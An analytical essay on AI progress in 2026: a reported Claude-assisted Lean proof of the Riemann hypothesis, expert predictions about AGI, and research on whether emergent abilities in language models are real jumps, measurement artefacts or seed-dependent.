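The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes are below any number x. For x = 1,000,000, it gives about 78,628. The true count is 78,498, so the error is about 130. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that this error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which here is 1,000.

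On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the right statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

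Alpöge contributed a great deal. In an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes working with Claude for months, deciding to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and finding the right counterpart of that setting in the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, Claude suggested a way to adapt a known argument that proves a version of the hypothesis for functions instead of whole numbers. The argument depends on how many times over a function equals zero at a point, which you can find by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. As a substitute, Claude proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, with about √X of them for a sum of length X, or about 1,000 for a sum of length one million.

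Mathematicians know that the proof is right, but they don't yet understand it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has been writing a readable guide with the help of AI. His draft, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), has 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

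Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This problem had been open since the late 1970s. It compares two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row,

determinant = ad − bc

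permanent = ad + bc

For a grid with 20 rows and columns, each formula has 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms. The minus signs in the determinant's formula allow a shortcut that computes it in a few thousand steps. The theorem shows that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications, because the number of steps must grow faster than any power of the grid's size. Both companies' proofs came with versions for Lean.

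### Paid work

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are much less like mathematics. They include building a small game, drawing architectural plans and animating a video, and took professionals about 29 hours on average. People supply the brief and files at the start and judge the result at the end, but nobody guides the agent in between.

Manus, the agent that reached 2.5% in October 2025, ran on language models from other companies. Agents at that time often delivered corrupted files or unfinished work. Fable reached 41.3% just over a year later. So the system now does some of the checking and correcting of drafts that people once did. But Fable's work would still disappoint the client on more than half of these projects.

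### Two readings of the Riemann proof

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Marcus's main reasons were that:

- an exceptional mathematician had to guide the work for months
- it relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines that people wrote over several years
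- few other fields have anything that can check an answer so reliably.

Marcus compared it to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, a use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

The point about guidance applies to this proof, but less to AI mathematics in general. Torres summarises a *Quanta* article that contrasts Alpöge's method with OpenAI's release of 377 results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. None of those results was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Marcus may still be right that no current model could have proved it alone. The comparison with Deep Blue seems weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people also use Claude models to write software and do freelance projects.

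The third reason is by far the best. Lean can reject a bad step within seconds or minutes, and a model can then try again, whereas a doctor who receives a wrong diagnosis from a model may not find out for months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who is far more alarmed than Marcus, accepts some of this. Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky worries that this includes making better AI. So he and Marcus disagree partly about how much of the world is testable, and mathematics can't settle that.

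Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, concluded more broadly that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, is arriving soon, according to Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* adds that Wang expects AI to automate a large part of scientific research, including research on AI. Wang called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. That may be a fair comparison of intellectual difficulty, but building the bomb also took factories, experiments and thousands of people, and a proof provides the least evidence about that sort of work.

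When Elon Musk announced that superintelligence was already here, Yann LeCun replied that it still can't drive a car everywhere and in all conditions, which a 17-year-old can learn to do in about 20 hours of practice, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). He added that robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without any special training. *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) also contrasts LeCun's reply with Wang's view.

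This argument works well against Musk, because a superintelligence should surpass people at nearly everything, but less well against Wang, who spoke of something on its way. It also doesn't rule out AGI if that means a system that can do people's cognitive work, since such a system might drive poorly. The 20-hour figure is also a little misleading, because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects move.

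### Where the models still fail

Tesla's newest car, the Cybercab, drives itself only in limited areas and conditions, according to Andhrajyothy. Musk has acknowledged problems with the safety, design and durability of Tesla's humanoid robot. Some of these problems involve motors and materials rather than intelligence, so robots are an imperfect test of whether neural networks can think.

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues, is a better test because a model can take it without a body. It has 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that some model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. For comparison, a system with an independent 97% chance of being right each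 time would get five answers in a row right 86% of the time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with these far less than with text.

The questions were chosen because models had failed on them, so models would probably score higher on a random set of easy questions. But an employee who misread one in ten simple charts would not last long in many jobs, even if they were very good at mathematics.

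The models also have trouble learning on the job. A person who spends a month at a company picks up hundreds of small facts about how it works. A language model's parameters normally stay the same while people use it, so anything it learns has to go into its notes or the text it is reading. Astra did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could carry forward only its notes. Fable's nearly perfect score two months later suggests that models can get much better at learning a new game within a session, but a game is short and its rules don't change.

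### The record of predictions

Besides Marcus, LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever, three people made notable predictions. François Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded ARC Prize. Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and wrote the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that growth in computation and better methods could bring AGI by 2027. These predictions are well known rather than randomly sampled, so counting hits and misses would not show which side forecasts better.

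| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | Wrong by early 2023 |
| Marcus, mid-2022 | In 2029 AI will still fail at five tasks, including cooking in any kitchen and turning any written proof into a checkable one | Not due; proofs look close, cooking does not |
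| LeCun, March 2023 | Long answers from language models will go wrong exponentially often unless developers redesign the models | Wrong where something can check the work |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | Not due |
| Amodei, October 2024 | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come as early as 2026 | True of some mathematics, doubtful elsewhere |
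| Marcus, 2024 | Methods that depend on checking answers will help more in mathematics than in other fields | Right so far |
| Chollet, December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 may score under 30% on the next ARC-AGI test | Right; it scored about 3% |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Within five years nobody sensible will use language models as the central part of an AI system | Not due, and no sign of it yet |
| Sutton, September 2025 | Systems that learn from their own experience will overtake those that start from human text | Has not happened |
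| Sutskever, November 2025 | A hundred times more scale will not transform everything | Untested, since methods have changed too |

LeCun's prediction about the table failed because he underestimated what text contains. He said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because no text explains such an obvious fact. But a model can infer this from stories in which people push tables, spill drinks and move house, even if no sentence states it.

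LeCun's argument about long answers is more interesting. Suppose each token has probability e of taking the answer somewhere wrong. If the errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, the probability that an answer of n tokens is right is

P(right) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. If errors accumulated at this rate, no model could write millions of lines of valid proof.

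LeCun's formula wrongly assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the 10,000-token answer is divided into ten parts, each with a 37% chance of being right, and a checker tests each part before the model goes on, the model needs about 2.7 attempts per part, or 27 in all. It would need about 22,000 if it could only check the complete answer. A proof checker therefore makes the number of attempts grow roughly linearly with the answer's length instead of exponentially. This also explains why Marcus was right that AI would progress fastest in mathematics. In fields where mistakes are hard to detect, LeCun's formula is more accurate, though models can catch some of their own mistakes by rereading their work.

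Marcus's five tasks for 2029 came from a bet he offered Musk, which he would lose if AI could do three of them. The Riemann proof is relevant to the task of converting published proofs into formal code. Its code depends directly only on Mathlib, but a number theorist quoted in *Quanta* says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of that work was not in Mathlib and had to be put into Lean. AI probably did this, since people are unlikely to have had enough time. But Marcus specified "arbitrary proofs", and one huge success doesn't show that AI can convert every published proof.

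Sutton's prediction is hard to judge. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Sutton argued that language models would be limited because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Reinforcement learning on tasks, which is a kind of learning from results, has since brought large gains, and this fits Sutton's view of what matters. But Sutton also said that starting from human knowledge and adding experience afterwards had always turned out badly in practice, and the best systems of 2026 were built that way. A system that began without human text and overtook them would vindicate Sutton, but none has done so yet.

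Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, told the same podcast two months later that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. He argued that models generalise much worse than people, and he expected a system that learns like a person in five to 20 years. The consistency scores on Google's exam fit this view, but the jump in paid work within a year of the interview shows that a model can generalise worse than people and still improve very quickly.

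Other predictions can't be checked. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field towards language models. To test this, we would have to know what researchers would have discovered otherwise.

The optimists' record is mixed too. Amodei's essay gave proving unsolved theorems as an example of what powerful AI would do, and that came true on the earliest date Amodei thought possible. But the essay also described a system that could do almost anything a person can do remotely with a computer, and a model that fails most freelance projects falls short of that. Musk said that Teslas would drive themselves everywhere by 2021, and they still don't. Forecasters can also be too cautious. A week before the Riemann proof, the forecasting site Metaculus put the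 likely date for one around 2035.

### LeCun's alternative

LeCun thinks language models are useful for handling symbols but will not lead to real intelligence. After 12 years at Meta, he left to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first round of funding, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The company is building world models, which are meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

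The design LeCun has promoted since 2022, the joint embedding predictive architecture, has two main parts. An encoder E turns what a camera sees at time t, xₜ, into a list of numbers. A predictor P takes that list and a possible action, aₜ, and predicts the list for the next moment. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and what the encoder makes of the next image:

loss = ‖P(E(xₜ), aₜ) − E(xₜ₊₁)‖²

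The system predicts the list rather than the image so that it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. The training method has to prevent the encoder from giving every image the same list, because the loss would then be zero even though the system had learned nothing. To plan, the system runs different sequences of actions through the predictor and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

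Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained first on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the recordings, and use them to pick up objects and put them in the right place. This is impressive for so little robot data, but tidying a bedroom, which an eight-year-old can do, is much harder.

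LeCun often supports the approach with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text a large language model trains on. The usual objection is that blind children become generally intelligent without this data. But they still have touch, hearing and a body, so the objection weakens the case for vision more than the case for physical experience.

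The encoder and predictor are neural networks, and in V-JEPA 2 they are transformers. So although LeCun rejects the claim that scaling language models will produce AGI, he does not rule out that a neural network could be an AGI.

### What deserves the credit

Today's systems combine pretraining with reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools and sometimes a proof checker, and it is hard to tell how much each part contributes. So if the next AGI candidate is another Claude or GPT rather than one of LeCun's world models, people will probably say that scaling worked, but it may not be clear that scaling was responsible.

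The first ARC-AGI test consists of puzzles in which you work out a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. According to ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, despite four years of larger training runs. In December 2024 o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation to answer. OpenAI had included some of the public puzzles in o3's training, which probably helped. Even so, Chollet concluded that nobody could have got this result by putting more computation into GPT-4.

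*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a cleaner comparison. The company took one pretrained model and trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its number of parameters did not change, so size explains none of the rise.

Size still mattered. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a much smaller model, it reached only 47%. The two models also had different pretraining data, so this doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model. The smaller model reached 72.6% when it learned from answers written by DeepSeek's best model, so a small model's ability can come partly from a larger one.

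Prices show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. Making a model larger raises the cost of each answer, so the savings must come from other changes, such as better training, more efficient software and cheaper chips. Some of these savings may still depend on size indirectly, if developers use large models to teach small ones.

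The achievements of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that systems developed from language models can become very capable, but much weaker evidence that scale alone made them so. A defender of scaling could reply that reinforcement learning and long reasoning are the "modest changes" the hypothesis always allowed, and that both improve with more computation. That is reasonable, but the defender would need to say which changes are too large to count as modest. Otherwise, if a future model also updated its parameters as it worked and learned from video as LeCun proposes, it might still contain a transformer that began by predicting text, and both LeCun and the defenders of scaling could claim to have been right.

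## What an emergent capability is and whether the jumps are real

If scale deserves credit for anything, it should be for abilities that large language models have and small ones lack. Researchers call such abilities emergent, but they use the word in at least four ways. People may call an ability emergent because:

- it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones
- it appears suddenly, at a size nobody predicted
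- nobody trained the model to have it
- training has reorganised the model internally, so that a simpler, higher-level description of it now works.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), where most of the debate starts, defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Taken literally, this also covers slow improvement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that professional basketball players also have abilities they lacked at the age of five. But Wei and colleagues added that nobody could predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Since then, the debate has mostly been about whether the abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably.

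The idea of a simpler description comes from complexity science. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of a fluid, whose flow you can predict from bulk properties such as mass and pressure without knowing the position of every molecule. This counts as emergence even if nothing happens abruptly. A computer program may fail until someone writes its last loop and then work perfectly, but that sudden improvement isn't emergence in this sense.

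The Othello network mentioned earlier may be emergent in some senses, but it hasn't been shown to be emergent in all of them. It learned only from sequences of legal moves, so nobody trained it to represent the board, and the board may be a simpler way to describe what the network is doing. But the researchers didn't compare small and large models, so we can't tell from their result whether the ability depends on size or appears suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues aren't certain that the network meets even their own definition, and they consider the evidence weak that a board model causes its moves. Another study found that the supposed board model was more like a large collection of rules of thumb.

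GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers is nearly the opposite case. Smaller versions couldn't do it, the improvement looked sudden, and pretraining didn't explicitly target arithmetic. But correct answers alone can't show that the network's internal organisation has changed.

### Where the jumps appeared

Wei and colleagues collected results from several families of language models, including Google's LaMDA and PaLM. In most of the tests, the model's input contained a few worked examples followed by a new question, and the model received no further training. The researchers counted an ability as emergent if models scored at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it. They also counted techniques, such as writing out intermediate steps, that helped only models above a certain size.

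| Ability or technique | Model | Training computation (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out steps helps with eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Writing out steps helps with maths word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
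| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions chosen to trip up GPT-3 | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

The computation in the last row is about 28,000 times that in the first, so abilities don't all emerge at a single scale. Even the same ability can emerge at different scales in different models. LaMDA needed about five times as much training computation as GPT-3 to get above chance on a similar arithmetic test.

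The Word in Context test is the best example for people who believe in scaling. When GPT-3 failed it, the model's developers suspected its design or training objective, and suggested trying a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed the test without such a change, scoring near chance at 62 billion parameters but well above it at 540 billion. So a model's failure at one size is weak evidence that its design is at fault.

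But the thresholds also depend on how developers train a model. The smaller PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, though both had at least twice as many parameters. Training a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got it to work with 11 billion. If "emergent" means absent from small models, an ability can therefore stop being emergent once somebody finds a better way to train them.

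### The mirage argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If errors are independent, as in LeCun's argument about long answers, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

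Three models of increasing size might get each token of a ten-token answer right with probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. They would then get the whole answer right about 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the time, so the smallest model seems to lack the ability completely and the largest seems to have acquired it. But the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 5 to 2 to 0.5.

A short test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, and it then looks the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

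GPT-3's arithmetic fits this explanation well. Krakauer and colleagues cite figures from a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), in which the 6-billion-parameter version got 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion version 8%, and the 175-billion version 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, which is only roughly true, the accuracy per digit was about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of about 19 percentage points per doubling in size from 6 to 13 billion parameters, and about 13 points per doubling from 13 to 175 billion. So per-digit accuracy improved, if anything, more slowly over the range where the leap appeared. The improvement looked like a leap partly because nobody had tested a model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

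In the first of three tests of their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens had to be added, deleted or changed to correct them, the jumps disappeared. When they kept the strict scoring but used more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

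"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly. The other gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and no marks otherwise. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence that these rules produce the jumps if most of the tests used them anyway. The paper tested this more directly by rescoring LaMDA's answers with a continuous measure, and the jumps vanished on the tasks it examined. It also points out that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family (nearly 90,000, by its count) that some jumps could occur by chance.

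Finally, they created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly.

The paper concludes only that some claimed emergent abilities seem to be mirages, and explicitly doesn't deny that language models can have emergent abilities. Public accounts went further. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the original findings as "debunked". That word was too strong, especially since Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring can disguise gradual improvement.

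### When the whole answer has to be right

People often need a fully correct answer, however the task is scored. Someone who asks for a sum wants the right total, and a program with one wrong line may not run. As CSET notes, a model that can almost do a task is often not much more useful than one that can't do it at all.

*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares the emergence of abilities to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post argues that many real tasks, particularly those that involve reasoning, are like the hurdle because one mistake can ruin everything that follows.

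Paid work is probably similar. Suppose a freelance project consists of 50 steps, and the client rejects the result if any of them goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 93% of the time would complete about 2.7% of projects, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete about 36%. Nobody has measured the steps in the Remote Labor Index this way, and agents can correct some of their mistakes. But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in a year could come from a fairly small improvement in reliability at each step.

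The mirage argument gives good reason to doubt that something must have changed abruptly inside the model, but much less reason to stop worrying about what models will suddenly be able to do. It would be more reassuring if researchers knew the right smooth measure beforehand, but they devised the ones in this dispute after seeing the jumps.

### Thresholds in the loss

Some jumps seem to remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests at regular points during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

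On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and school maths problems in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on the same four tests.

They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This would explain why size seemed to matter so much. If every model trains on the same amount of text, larger models reach a lower loss, so a threshold in the loss looks like a threshold in size. But a smaller model can cross the loss threshold by training on more text. For example, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta beat GPT-3 on MMLU because it trained on more tokens and better-filtered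 data.

Du and colleagues then checked whether the thresholds were an artifact of how the exams were scored. They rescored the two sets of exams by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the thresholds remained. They also used the Brier score, the continuous measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used for LaMDA. It adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

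The fall in the Brier score before the loss reached 2.2 need not reflect gradual learning, because a model can halve its score just by becoming less overconfident. On a test with four options, each correct equally often, a model that gives option A a probability of 100% whatever the question scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold. They suspect that the same is true of the LaMDA results, where only the largest model seems to beat guessing, though they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

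This is a good reply, but it supports a milder claim than a sudden leap, because the scores began to rise at the threshold and then climbed gradually. Du and colleagues also used continuous measures only for the multiple-choice exams. They scored the maths problems by exact match, so the mirage argument might still explain that threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so we can't compare it with Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94 or use it to work out what loss an AGI would need.

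Other experiments on small models also found thresholds. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes learned to resume a previously seen sequence at about the same loss, although in one case the "tiny" model's loss was slightly higher. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including measures of vocabulary and word length, changed abruptly at the same point. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token, both during training and between model sizes. So strict scoring explains many of the jumps, but probably not all.

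### The same recipe with a different seed

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one training run at each model size. But the result also depends on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models that differed only in their seeds, and found that some learned a skill while others did not.

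Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote each answer backwards, starting with the last digit, and had hints marking the positions of the digits. The researchers trained models from 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The researchers found similar clusters in a counting task, with 250 seeds at each size.

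These clusters can make a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose a model that learns the skill scores 90% and a model that doesn't scores 5%, and larger models are more likely to learn it:

| Model size | Chance of learning the skill | Average over many runs | One series of single runs | Another series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 30.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.5% | 90% | 5% |
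| 4 | 70% | 64.5% | 90% | 5% |
| 5 | 90% | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

The chance of success and the average both rise evenly. But if two researchers each train one model at each size, one might conclude that the skill emerges at size 3 and the other that it emerges at size 5. With these numbers, 57% of such series of models would show a single clean jump, and most of the others would go up and down.

The addition experiment showed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. But one change was abrupt, since no model below a certain size learned the skill at all. In the counting task, for example, single-layer models could count almost perfectly over the lengths they had trained on, but never over longer ones, however wide Zhao and colleagues made them. The minimum size for each skill was well below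 the size at which most runs succeeded.

The average could also mislead. In the counting task, the successful models kept getting better as width increased. Over part of the range, the average fell only because fewer runs succeeded, but the drop made size look harmful.

Strict scoring doesn't explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they rescored the additions by the model's loss on the worst token in each answer, which changes smoothly as the model improves.

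Training a real language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so they took a shortcut. They started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model from Alibaba with about half a billion parameters, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture:

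- With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored close to 0%.
- With 10%, they split into a cluster near 0% and a cluster at 25% or above.
- With more than 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher.

Increasing the model's size had a similar effect to adding data. With 10% MMLU questions, a version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher. The smaller model's clusters also appeared in its loss on the MMLU questions, and a statistical test found that they were very unlikely to be due to chance. But its loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump, so two models can look equally good at predicting text and still differ in whether they have learned a particular skill.

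The skill here was modest, though. Guessing gets 25% on MMLU, and a model scores near 0% only if it fails to give valid answers. So the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, though some of the better models had also recovered a little knowledge. Part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU may also reflect learning the format, which makes it less impressive.

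In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two grammar rules, "move the main verb's auxiliary to the front" and "move the first auxiliary to the front". For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule, which is correct, gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the second gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on sentences like this, applying neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models had learned to follow a rule, and the seed determined which one.

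Some evidence suggests that seeds usually matter less than this. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared three seeds for a model with 3 billion parameters and found average test scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a component that helps models continue repeated patterns appeared at nearly the same point in training for all three seeds. But an average over many tests can hide a failure on one test, and three runs are too few to reliably find a small cluster of runs. If one run in ten fails to learn a skill, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all learn it.

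Nobody knows how much the abilities of the largest models depend on the random seed, because no company trains dozens of copies of one. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the seed matters most for skills a model is only just large enough to learn. If so, the abilities that people find most surprising in a new model may be the ones most likely to depend on its seed. Researchers would then need to report how likely a model of a given size is to learn an ability, rather than say on the evidence of one run that it "emerges at 10²³ operations".

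### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Even a real jump may not bring a model closer to general intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. They call a capability emergent only if the model performs well and its network has formed a new, simplified representation that explains the performance. Possible signs include a sudden reorganisation, a compressed internal model of the data, a small set of reusable building blocks, and success on tasks unlike those in training.

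They set a high standard for emergence in language models because the models learn from an enormous amount of human knowledge. A wave forms from water molecules, which are simple parts following simple rules. But when a language model solves a problem, the solution may already have been in its training text, so we have to look inside the model to find out whether anything has emerged.

Krakauer and colleagues argue that intelligence means doing "more with less". They define emergent intelligence as the use of simplified representations to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort. For example, people who understand the inverse-square law for gravity can apply it by analogy to electricity and sound. A calculator, by contrast, is highly capable but can't adapt its methods to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models had at best shown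 emergent capabilities.

The models of 2026 make that conclusion harder to defend. When Claude adapted an argument about functions to whole numbers for the Riemann proof, it used the kind of analogy that Krakauer and colleagues associate with mathematicians. Alpöge had pointed it towards the analogy, but a calculator couldn't have adapted the argument with any amount of guidance. Astra also did more with less on unfamiliar games, at least in the number of actions it took.

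In other respects, the models still need more input to achieve more. They train on far more text than any person reads or hears, and Google's exam showed that they answer easy questions less consistently than a person who understood the idea would.

Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and monkeys learned, by trial and error, which symbols went together in two different contexts. Both developed a pattern of brain activity that represented the context. When researchers instead explained the task to people, the same pattern formed within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has shown anything like this in a language model. Today's models can do new tasks from a short written explanation, but it is an open question whether the explanation reorganises their internal activity in a comparable way.

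The simplified internal representation is the hardest requirement to check. Researchers have found reusable parts in small networks, such as the component that looked up and copied answers in the algebra experiments. But the public evidence for Astra and Claude is mostly about behaviour, which Krakauer and colleagues don't accept as proof on its own.

How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A system that could do all the cognitive work people do, but needed far more data and electricity to learn it, would lack emergent intelligence as Krakauer and colleagues define it. It would still be an AGI under definitions based on matching people's abilities or doing their jobs. ARC Prize's definition of AGI is closer to Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergent intelligence because it includes efficient learning.

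## Theories of when capabilities appear

Strict scoring and differences between seeds account for many of the jumps, but neither explanation helps a developer predict what the next model will be able to do. That requires a theory of when abilities appear. With a complete theory, a developer could predict before training starts, for example, that a transformer trained on a particular mixture of text will multiply four-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time once training reaches 2 × 10²³ operations, and that nine runs in ten will reach that accuracy between 1 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ operations.

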